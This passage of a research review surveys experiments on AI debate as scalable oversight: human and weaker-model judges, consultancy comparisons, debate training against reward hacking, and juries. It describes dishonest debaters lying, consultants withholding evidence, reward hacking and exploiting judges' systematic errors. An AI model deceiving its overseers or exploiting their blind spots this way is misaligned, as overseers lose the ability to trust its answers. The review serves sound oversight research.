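| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | About 50% (judges' own starting estimates) | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
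| Radhakrishnan, before training | Claude 2 | Claude 2 | 67% | Not reported | 73% |
| Radhakrishnan, after training | Claude 2 | Claude 2 | 67% | Not reported | 78% |

The third row is the most impressive, because the human judges who answered alone did little better than guessing. The blind judge's 67 per cent is surprisingly high for two-answer questions. The model may have found clues in the wording of the answers, or it may have seen the stories in training. Michael and colleagues had pointed out this second risk for any AI judge on these public-domain texts.

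In all three experiments, the judge read the whole exchange and decided which side was right. None of them used decomposition, so they don't test whether a judge can decide a debate from its final step alone.

### How much the verified quotations did

These judges lacked the story, but they didn't reason any worse than the debaters. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, the same people judged some debates and argued in others. Khan and colleagues' language-model judge scored 48 per cent without the story, 76 per cent with a debate, and 92.5 per cent when it could read the story. Its difficulty therefore came almost entirely from missing facts, and debate closed about 60 per cent of the gap.

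Khan and colleagues also varied what the debaters could show the judge. The judge's accuracy fell when the debaters could argue but not provide verified quotations, because the dishonest debater could lie more easily. Accuracy was much higher when they could only quote than when they could do both, so in this test the arguments about inference helped the dishonest side. This suggests that much of the judge's accuracy came from reading the right passages, though the only judge was GPT-4-Turbo, and a human might make better use of the arguments.

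Khan and colleagues accept that their results hold only where debaters can give the judge verified evidence. Without it, a dishonest debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer is right, and the judge could not tell. They suggest that other subjects need their own kinds of evidence, such as experimental data in physics. In a dispute about inference, however, both sides have already accepted the evidence.

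The choice of questions skewed the experiments in the same direction. Both teams kept only questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered the same way, which excluded most questions on which people who have read the story still disagree. Even so, the debaters in Michael and colleagues' experiment, who had read the stories, rated about 10 per cent of the questions as equally arguable either way and thought the official answer to another 3 per cent was wrong.

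The remaining questions still took some interpretation, because Michael and colleagues dropped those that a sentence or two of the story could settle. The judge often had to infer a character's motive from several scattered passages. In one question, the judge had to decide whether Pashkov, a Soviet spy, sells weapons to two Cubans to make them scapegoats for his own plans, which is the official answer, or to cause trouble for the Americans.

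In one debate on this question, two copies of GPT-4 relied on the same genuine quotation, in which Pashkov tells the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." One copy took this as his real motive and the other as part of a scheme to create a diversion. The judge asked them to explain why their readings differed, and for six rounds gave each answer a 50 per cent chance. After the seventh, the judge called the argument "circular" and chose the right answer with 65 per cent confidence.

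Two people debated the same question in three rounds. The honest debater quoted a later passage in which Pashkov, who has taken an invoice from the Cubans, leaves it in a stolen car, and another in which the police find it. Pashkov had said the line about the United States before any of this happened. The judge's confidence in the right answer rose to 99 per cent.

These transcripts are anecdotes that Michael and colleagues chose as illustrations, but they show how finding another sentence can settle a dispute over what one sentence implies. The GPT-4 debaters had also quoted the discovery of the invoice, but they didn't use the order of events to explain what Pashkov was doing. The human debater supplied one more fact and a short inference that any reader could follow.

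The judge had less evidence for deciding another question, which was whether a coldly logical character is at odds with himself after killing a man or has been completely won over by logic. One debater quoted the description of a tear on his cheek, and the other quoted his remark that something inside him was dead. Both quotations were genuine, and the judge had to weigh one against the other. The judge stopped after one round and chose the wrong answer.

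### Where the judges went wrong

Michael and colleagues reviewed every human debate and consultancy in which the judge was wrong, about two dozen of each, and recorded the causes. A mistake could have several causes. The table lists the ones most relevant to facts and inference.

| Cause of the wrong verdict | Debates | Consultancies |
|---|---|---|
| The honest side didn't present important evidence when it was needed | 46% | 20% |
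| The judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 38% | 20% |
| The dishonest side exploited a mistaken intuition of the judge's | 29% | 24% |
| The judge stopped after one round | 25% | 8% |
| The judge couldn't get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant | – | 52% |
| The question turned on slight differences in meaning | 8% | 0% |
| The answer required large inferences or guesses beyond the text | 4% | 8% |

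The most common problem in consultancy was missing evidence, which an opponent can supply. Few consultancies went as well as one in which the judge obtained the missing evidence without an opponent, by repeatedly asking the consultant to fill in the text between two quotations until the relevant law appeared.

Missing evidence was also the most common cause of wrong verdicts in debates. This is encouraging because better debaters should leave out less. Khan and colleagues found much the same when they read their own debates. Judges usually reached the wrong verdict because the honest debater made a weak case, often by quoting the wrong passages.

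The second and third causes, in which judges overlooked a good argument or trusted a wrong intuition, are more worrying for disputes about inference. Michael and colleagues expect training to help with many of the judges' mistakes. Only two or three debates failed because of fine differences in meaning or large inferences, but the way the researchers chose the questions made such failures rare.

### Physics problems with nothing hidden

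OpenAI's physics debates of 2019, which Barnes and Christiano describe in *Writeup*, gave the judge every fact at the start. One question was about an ice cube with a large air bubble in it, floating in water. Does the water level fall, stay the same or rise when the ice melts? (It stays the same. Floating ice pushes aside its own weight of water, the bubble weighs almost nothing, and the melted ice is exactly that weight of water.)

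The team had also tried questions about a hidden text. They chose puzzles from the book *Thinking Physics* because the puzzles involve concepts that confuse a lay judge, and they thought debate had to be able to handle such concepts. They wanted questions that attentive judges often got wrong and debaters could reliably get right, with no simple argument that settled them. They also wanted debaters to answer from understanding instead of observation. One question about a slinky, the toy spring, caused trouble because videos clearly showed what it did, but nobody on the team could find a convincing explanation. In the story experiments, by contrast, researchers kept the questions that reading the text would settle.

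At first the debaters wrote free-text statements of up to 350 characters. The team planned to show the transcripts to many online workers and compare their verdicts with the answers they gave before reading anything and after reading a single explanation, which might be right or wrong. The team dropped this plan partly because the workers rushed. It then used capable, motivated judges who could question the debaters, but the debates still didn't work reliably, even when these judges spent about an hour on them.

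Barnes and Christiano attribute much of this to evasion, which later led them to structure debates into rounds. In one debate about ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same even if the density varied within the ice. The dishonest debater didn't want to answer, so they asked what "the density varying" meant and added a new question about something else. The judge couldn't easily keep track of which questions were still unanswered.

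These debates are the best early evidence that debate has more trouble with inference than with missing facts, because the debaters were experts and the judges were capable people with plenty of time. But the team published no accuracy figures for the free-text debates, so we don't know whether debate helped the judges a little or not at all. The human judges in the story experiments, who scored 84 and 88 per cent, would also have missed the team's target of more than 90 per cent, so the contrast between success and failure comes partly from judging the experiments by different standards.

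### Ninety seconds with the whole story

In 2022, Parrish and colleagues ran two experiments that fall between the two kinds. Both used questions from QuALITY, as Michael and colleagues later did, but let the judges see the whole story for 90 seconds. In one experiment each debater made a single argument, and in the other they could also rebut their opponent once. Neither format significantly improved the judges' accuracy.

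Judges in these experiments could search the story for a passage and look at the text around it, but they didn't have time to read the rest. At an ordinary reading speed of 250 words a minute, a person reads fewer than 400 words in 90 seconds, and the stories run to about 5,000. The experiments are sometimes counted as ones in which the judge had all the evidence, but this is true only in principle.

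Michael and colleagues suggest several reasons why their result was better. Their debates had no fixed length, so a debater always had to expect another reply, and the judge could ask questions. Their judges also got information about the story only from the debaters. In the earlier experiment, judges could look at the story themselves, and may have paid little attention to the arguments because they learned as much from skimming. If so, debate looked better in the later experiment partly because judges had less information without it.

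The null results therefore suggest that a short debate may add little for a judge who can get the facts another way. They don't show that debate fails when people disagree about inference.

### Many tasks, with and without hidden text

Kenton and colleagues compared the two kinds of experiment in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). In some tasks, the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. In others, which included mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images, the judge had the same information as the debaters but was a weaker model. They compared debate with consultancy and with the judge answering alone.

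Debate did better than consultancy on every task when the consultant had an even chance of being assigned the wrong answer. Judges also did better with debate than alone on the tasks with a hidden text, but results on the other tasks were mixed. Michael put it more bluntly in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* (2024), saying that this work had found no positive results for debate on questions without a text to consult, which he called a little disappointing.

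Debate can beat consultancy and still be no better than letting the judge answer alone. Suppose a judge answering alone gets 70 per cent of a set of mathematics problems right. A consultant who defends the wrong answer half the time might lower that to 60 per cent, while a debate leaves it at 70. When the judge can already see the problem, the important comparison is with answering alone.

When consultants and debaters could choose which answer to defend, debate still outperformed consultancy, because the judge was less often convinced of a wrong answer. Stronger debaters also made the judge more accurate, though the effect was smaller than in earlier studies.

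### Other differences between the two kinds of task

Kenton and colleagues' results suggest that the success of debate with hidden texts doesn't automatically carry over to problems the judge can see. They don't establish that debate can pass on facts but can't correct reasoning, because the tasks also differed in several other ways.

Hiding a text from the judge guarantees that the debaters know something useful that the judge doesn't, but a stronger model has no guaranteed advantage on a mathematics problem. If neither the model nor the judge can solve the problem, or if the judge can solve it nearly as well as the model, a debate can add little, which fits what Elasky and colleagues found. A judge who hasn't seen the text can do little more than guess, so almost any true information helps. A judge who sees the whole problem may start well above 50 per cent accuracy, and a persuasive wrong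 argument can then do more harm.

In the text tasks, quotations also serve as evidence, and a program can check whether they are genuine. A step in a logic puzzle can't be checked this way unless someone provides a tool for it. Khan and colleagues thought that debates about mathematics might need access to simulators for this reason. If such a tool made debate work on mathematics, the earlier failure would have come from the lack of a trusted check, and the judge's reasoning might already have been good enough.

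Assigning the answers creates another difference, because one debater must defend a wrong answer, and models trained to be honest may do this badly. Khan and colleagues found that their models often conceded when arguing for the wrong side, so the researchers chose plausible wrong answers to reduce the problem. A debater can defend a wrong reading of a story if the story is ambiguous enough, but may have nothing sensible to say for a wrong answer to a sum. A weak defence could make debate look better than it would against a determined liar, or give the judge little to learn from.

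The debaters and judges in Kenton and colleagues' experiments had no training in debate, although the original proposal depends on it. Without training, a debater may know where an argument fails and never mention it, and a judge may ignore a sound objection, as people did in more than a third of the human debates that went wrong. GPT-4 did poorly in 2023, but Khan and colleagues succeeded on similar questions within months, which is a good reason not to treat a failure by untrained models as permanent.

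A cleaner test would give the same judge the same questions under four conditions, with and without the story and with and without a debate. Khan and colleagues reported three of these for their language-model judge, but not the one in which the judge reads the story and then hears a debate. Their questions would have been too easy for that condition, because a judge that scores 92.5 per cent after reading the story has little room to improve. The test needs questions that the judge often gets wrong even with all the facts, and debaters who are known to do better on them.

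## How capable the judge has to be: experiments and training results

Elasky and colleagues came close to running that test. Their judges saw every fact and still often made mistakes, and the debaters were stronger models that did better on the same problems. The problems were 976 competitive-programming problems and 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a benchmark where the solver works out a rule from examples of coloured grids and applies it to a new grid. A program could check every answer, so the researchers knew which verdicts were right.

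One copy of the stronger model, the proposer, wrote an answer. Another copy, the critic, agreed or disagreed with it and gave reasons. After both had made two more speeches, the weaker model, the judge, ruled the answer right or wrong. For comparison, the judge also ruled on answers that the proposer defended without a critic (open consultancy) and on answers that came with no further argument.

Most of the answers were right, so accuracy would overstate the ability of a judge that accepts nearly everything. Elasky and colleagues therefore used macro-F1, which averages one score for recognising right answers and another for recognising wrong ones. If 61 per cent of the answers are right, a judge that accepts them all has an accuracy of 61 per cent but a macro-F1 of only 38 out of 100. The table gives macro-F1 for each type of help. The last column shows how often the judge checked the answer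 for itself in debates where its verdict was correct.

| Debater and judge | Task | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Answer only | Consultancy | Debate | Judge checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63% | 13% | 72 | 77 | 91 | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61% | 29% | 62 | 62 | 77 | 100% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% | 65% | 66 | 69 | 83 | 98% |
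| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% | 59% | 79 | 78 | 79 | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% | 52% | 73 | 74 | 74 | 53% |

Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 points for the Gemini, Opus and larger Qwen pairings, and made no measurable difference for the other two. The larger Qwen pairing's gain fell to about 7 points when the judge had a simpler prompt. Most of the improvement came from rejecting wrong answers. Judges in the three pairings that gained accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of them, while rejecting right answers about as often as before. On the programming problems, replacing the critic with a second consultant didn't produce the same gain, so the improvement didn't come simply from giving the judge more to read.

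### Too weak to check, or too close to gain

Elasky and colleagues infer that debate helps only when the critic classifies answers better than the judge and the judge checks the critic's claims. In the two pairings that met neither condition, the judges checked less once a critic had spoken. The gpt-oss judge's rate of checking fell from 82 per cent in consultancies to 31 per cent in debates.

Being able to solve the problems wasn't what mattered. Gemini 3 Flash solved only 13 per cent of the logic puzzles alone, so it was nowhere near level 4, but it gained 14 points from debate. A judge who can't find the rule behind a set of grids may still be able to confirm that a proposed rule fails on one of them, which is level 3. Qwen3-4B could solve half of its programming problems and gained nothing. (The tasks differ, so this comparison is only suggestive.)

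A judge can therefore fail to benefit from a debate in two ways. It may be too weak to check the critic's claims, so it can't tell a good objection from a bad one. Or it may be so close to the critic in ability that the critic points out nothing it would have missed. The gpt-oss judge scored 79 both with a debate and from the answers alone. As AI systems improve, the people supervising them should face the first problem more often and the second less often.

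Other explanations remain possible, because there were only five pairings and the models that gained were also the most capable overall. Elasky and colleagues call their explanation a well-supported hypothesis about these pairings and don't claim it is a general law.

In June 2026, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal added mathematics problems in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, which reported gains over consultancy in five of eight combinations of models and tasks. The two gains on mathematics shrink or disappear when debate is compared with showing the judge only the answer. The gpt-oss judge scored 75 with a debate and 68 with consultancy, but it also scored 75 with the answer alone. The consultant had misled it, and the critic undid the harm. The larger Qwen pairing gained 15 points over consultancy but only 5 over the answer alone. On logic and programming, the three successful pairings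 also beat the answer alone by 15 to 19 points.

The mathematics update also makes it less clear that successful judges were checking. The judge in the larger Qwen pairing had a recall (the share of cases it correctly identified) of 88 per cent when the critic was right and 47 per cent when the critic was wrong. Some of that fall is expected because critics tend to go wrong on hard questions. But Elasky and colleagues concluded that the judge was probably "just rubber stamping" the critic much of the time. That seems inconsistent with a checking rate of 98 per cent, though the judge may have worked through the problem and then accepted the critic's conclusion anyway. The checking rates also cover only verdicts that were correct.

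If judges were mostly deferring, these experiments support the idea that a judge can do well by trusting the right expert, but they are weaker evidence about judges who follow the reasoning. Trust worked here because the critic was free to say what it believed. A judge would do very badly if it deferred in the same way to a critic whose only aim was to win. A commenter who had worked on earlier debate experiments objected that the setup wasn't adversarial debate and sounded like "a scaffolded grader". Elasky and colleagues agreed that it was non-adversarial, and want to test adversarial debate too.

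Removing the later speeches changed at most 6 per cent of verdicts in the successful pairings, so nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. None of the debaters narrowed the disagreement over several rounds to a final step, the way supporters of decomposition would want them to.

### Questions that experts find hard

Small models make poor judges when the questions are hard enough. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used expert-level multiple-choice questions, many in graduate-level science. They kept 620 cases in which two strong models disagreed and one was right. The judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, got only about 20 per cent right without help.

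| Help the judge received | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| Debate | 49% |
| Separate arguments from both models, with no exchange | 57% |
| Collaborative discussion between the models | 62% |

On these questions, the large apparent improvement from debate came from showing the judges which two answers were worth considering. On average, debate did not help them choose between the two. They did no better than tossing a coin between the models' answers, which would have scored 50 per cent. Always siding with the more accurate model of each pair would have scored about 65.

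Results differed between judges, which the average doesn't show. On one set of graduate science questions, GPT-4o-mini picked the right answer in 64 to 69 per cent of debates, depending on the debaters, while Gemma-3-4B stayed at about 50 per cent. On the hardest questions, GPT-4o-mini was right only about a third of the time. The same judge could therefore benefit from debate on one set of questions but not on another, so how expert a judge must be depends on the question.

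In the collaborative method, the two models look for the source of their disagreement, and either can change its answer. They agreed in at least 96 per cent of cases, and GPT-4o-mini then almost always accepted their shared answer. This leaves the judge little to decide, which helps explain why weak judges gained from the method. With stronger judges, debate did about 3 to 4 points better than collaboration. However, Jiang and colleagues assume that the models are trying to reach the truth. Debate is for situations in which we can't assume that, and if both models agreed on a wrong answer, a judge that relied on their agreement would have no warning.

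Debate also gets harder to judge as the gap in ability widens. Engels and colleagues measured this in 2025 with four oversight games, one of which was debate. They measured ability with Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players. A player rated 400 points above an opponent can expect about 91 per cent of the available points. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate had the highest success rate of the four games at a given gap, but success fell in every game as the supervised system grew stronger.

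Elo measures how well someone plays a game overall, so we can't use it to tell which of the judge's abilities fell behind. The Gemini judge was much worse than its debater at solving puzzles and still gained a great deal. A judge that can still check the debater's work may lose little by being worse at solving, but even a small gap in checking ability may make debate fail.

### People judging unfamiliar science

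People may judge differently from small models, because a person can be ignorant of a subject and still reason well. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports 507 decisions by people without expertise in the topics. The researchers wrote pairs of true and false statements about ten developments in science and technology, such as quantum computers and nuclear fusion. Each person chose a statement, read a debate or talked with a consultant, and then chose again. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for one of the statements, in three turns of at most 100 words.

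The experiment had five conditions. In two of them, people later discussed the debate, and the table shows the answers they gave before that discussion.

| What people received | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 51% | 49% |
| Debate | 41% | 58% |
| Debate, followed by a different question on the same topic | 51% | 58% |
| Debate, before a discussion with other people | 52% | 63% |
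| Debate, before a discussion with two AI models | 50% | 54% |

The main result, the rise from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, was the only one of these changes that was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. It may overstate the usual effect, because that group happened to start well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The three groups that answered the same question before and after a debate gained about 10 points on average. Consultancy did not improve accuracy, but this was the version with an assigned answer, which is easy for debate to beat.

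Even after a debate, people were wrong about 40 per cent of the time, but those who put their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74 per cent of the time. Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy in the experiment on cognitive biases, so it may be useful only when nobody is deliberately exploiting the judge's biases.

These questions require judges to make inferences while missing relevant facts. For example, a judge who thinks that supersonic aircraft have never existed has to decide whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which is true, or paid for exploratory research and then gave up, which is false. The judge has to work out which story fits better with everything else the debaters have said. The results don't show how much of the gain came from learning facts and how much from reasoning better about them. The researchers say the difficulty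 came more from unfamiliar content than from long chains of reasoning.

### What the judge already believes

A judge with a firm opinion may listen to a debate differently. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment*, the study of beliefs about COVID-19 and climate change, Rahman and colleagues also gave some AI judges the personas of people with mainstream or sceptical views. These judges did better than the human judges and the AI judges without personas.

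Carro and colleagues chose less familiar topics, on which people should hold weaker opinions. People who were less confident beforehand gained about 4 or 5 points more from a debate, but a difference this small could easily be due to chance.

They also told AI judges to hold a true or a false general belief about each topic. Claude Sonnet 4 mostly stuck to the belief it was given. Its accuracy went from 91 per cent before the debate to 93 per cent after it with a true belief, and from 13 to 8 per cent with a false one. Gemini 2.5 Pro was easier to correct, and its accuracy with a false belief rose from 4 to 20 per cent. Being told to hold a belief isn't the same as having one, and the judges were also told to change their minds if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so these results may partly reflect how each model handled conflicting instructions.

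When the AI judges were not instructed to hold a belief, the results were mixed. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85 to 79 per cent, which may be chance, and the much smaller Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72 to 48. The stronger models had probably learned many of the answers in training, so debate could help them less than it could help people.

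Carro and colleagues tentatively suggest that debate works best when the gap between judge and debaters is neither too small nor too large. Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to the debaters to benefit, and Gemma-3-4B too weak to evaluate them. But they also think the gap was largest for the human judges, who did benefit. The difference between knowledge and reasoning might explain this. The human judges knew little about quantum computers but could probably tell whether an argument was coherent, while Gemma-3-4B started with more of the right answers but was easily talked out of them. If that's right, a judge needs reasoning ability more than knowledge, though an experiment would have to vary the two separately to show it.

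### What training changes

None of these debaters had been trained for the task, and training can change both what debaters say and how well the judge evaluates it. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained debaters on two-answer questions about the QuALITY stories, and the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Training consultants to be more persuasive produced no such improvement.

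*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) moved to competition-style mathematics and let the judge see every problem. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, could solve about 67 per cent of the problems and stayed fixed during training. The model being trained, from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash class, began slightly below that level and soon passed it. In debate training, one copy of this model solved a problem and another argued that the solution was wrong. The judge then voted eight times. The solver's reward was the share of votes for its solution, and the critic's reward was the remaining share.

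| What set the reward | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge, with no critic | 72.6% |
| The judge, after hearing a critic | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by two percentage points, which closed about 45 per cent of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts alone and training on the correct answers. The gain is small, but with a critic, accuracy held up and the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. Without one, the verdicts became steadily less reliable as training went on, and the solver's accuracy fell after its peak. This stability matters a great deal in real use, where nobody would have the correct answers and developers therefore wouldn't know when to stop training.

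To test how much the judge's ability mattered, the researchers switched off its private reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than fifty words, which made its verdicts less reliable. With this weakened judge, a solver that could also reply to the critic was nearly as accurate as one with the unrestricted judge and a single critique. The reply brought no advantage with the unrestricted judge. A longer debate can thus make up for part of a judge's weakness, at least when the debaters train together. Elasky and colleagues found no such benefit from extra speeches, even with weak judges, but their debaters had not been trained.

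Kenton and colleagues also tested how well a critic could do if it learned from the correct answers. When it only had to say whether a solution was right, it learned to do so accurately. When its reward depended on convincing the judge of the truth, it improved slowly, perhaps because the judge was too hard to persuade or too inconsistent. So the critic could identify the right verdict much more easily than get the judge to accept it. On this reference's scale, the judge wasn't reliably at level 3 on these problems, and a more knowledgeable critic would have been of limited help.

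The rules may have made the judge's work harder than necessary. The judge had to rule on the final number, whether or not the reasoning behind it was sound. A solution can contain a mistake and still end with the right number, so a judge who confirmed a mistake might then have to solve the problem, which is level 4. In the theory of debate, exposing the false step is enough to decide the debate.

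Debaters can learn to exploit a judge's errors, and Kenton and colleagues think debaters will do so unless the rules restrict them. The researchers limited each critique to 150 words. Such a limit also leaves little room to explain a subtle mistake, and even less to teach the judge a concept, which the critics of decomposition would say some judges need.

In a similar training experiment, on easier mathematics, the solver became more accurate even as the judge's verdicts got worse. Suppose a judge accepts 40 per cent of right solutions and 10 per cent of wrong ones. It rejects most right solutions, but they are still four times as likely to be rewarded as wrong ones, so the solver can still learn to produce them. A judge that is harsh on everything may therefore be good enough for training, provided that better answers still earn more reward, but it would be nearly useless to someone who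 wants to know whether a particular answer is true.

It's still unclear how much training the critic adds. *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (Arcadia Alignment, 2026) imitated training with less compute by generating 50 answers to each question and 50 critiques of each answer, then favouring those that did best with the judge. On programming problems, favouring answers this way lowered accuracy, and adding a critic prevented the drop. Favouring the strongest critiques as well made no measurable difference. In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary tests, however, using a critic that didn't train alongside the solver was no better than using no critic.

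Neither result is firm, because Arcadia Alignment's main tests used only 28 questions and couldn't detect small effects. If an untrained critic were enough, though, competition between debaters would matter less than the theory suggests, and debate would look more like ordinary checking by a second model.

These experiments also stop after a critique or a reply, so they don't test whether training teaches debaters to break an argument down. Guan and Hou did train models on prover-estimator debate in *When Debate Fails*, and they report misaligned incentives even though the rewards closely followed the theory.

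### How good the rulings must be

Developers who rely on debate will eventually have to say why they trust the result. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Buhl and colleagues sketched one in 2025 for a system trained by debate. As Elasky and colleagues summarise it, the argument depends on debate supplying a reward that developers can trust. It also makes assumptions about whether training converges, whether the model explores enough possible behaviours, and whether obfuscated arguments are under control.

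A judge doesn't have to know the answers to supply a reward like that, but being right most of the time isn't enough if the mistakes always fall on the same questions. Suppose the winner of each debate gains one point and the loser loses one. If a judge rules wrongly at random in 10 per cent of debates, the honest debater still gains 0.8 points on average, whatever the question. A second judge is also right 90 per cent of the time, but is always wrong on the same 10 per cent of questions, perhaps those that involve base rates. On these, the dishonest debater gains a point every time, so further training reinforces the dishonesty.

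So it matters a lot whether a judge's mistakes follow a pattern. According to Carro and colleagues, Voudouris and colleagues argued in 2026 that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and that diverse juries might reduce the danger. In a 2025 research agenda on cognitive science, Irving had also suggested using several judges.

As with agreement among experts, adding judges helps only if they don't share the mistake. If each of seven jurors has a 60 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, the majority will be right 71 per cent of the time. But if a common misconception lowers each juror's chance to 40 per cent, the majority will be right only 29 per cent of the time, less often than a single juror. Jurors with different training are less likely to share a misconception, so the jury might need to include someone who has worked with gauges and someone who analyses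 whole bridges, rather than seven members of the same firm.

Carro and colleagues tried several kinds of jury. When they grouped the individual judges and took a majority vote, accuracy rose from 43 per cent before the debate to 63 per cent after it. When they gave more weight to confident jurors, it rose from 46 to 65 per cent. These figures reuse the individual judgments, so they aren't separate evidence that debate works. Letting people talk to each other afterwards made no difference, and neither did adding AI models to the discussion.

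Juries of AI models did worse. Seven copies of the same model were no better than three, and requiring three copies to reach a consensus lowered their accuracy from 49 to 44 per cent. In juries of copies, judges in the minority switched from the right answer to the wrong one more often than the reverse. Seven-member juries of different models improved from 58 to 64 per cent when they discussed the debate. Those models also had different personas, so we don't know which kind of diversity helped.

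Before relying on a judge, developers could look for its weaknesses. Elasky and colleagues propose an audit that measures whether the critic is better than the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. Such an audit needs questions with known answers, such as programming puzzles, and a judge who does well on those may still have a blind spot about strain gauges. Voudouris and colleagues argue that what matters is how the jury performs on the worst claim a debater can steer it towards. Carro and colleagues' experiment assigned debaters the statements they had to argue for, so no debater was free to look for the claim that most jurors would get wrong.
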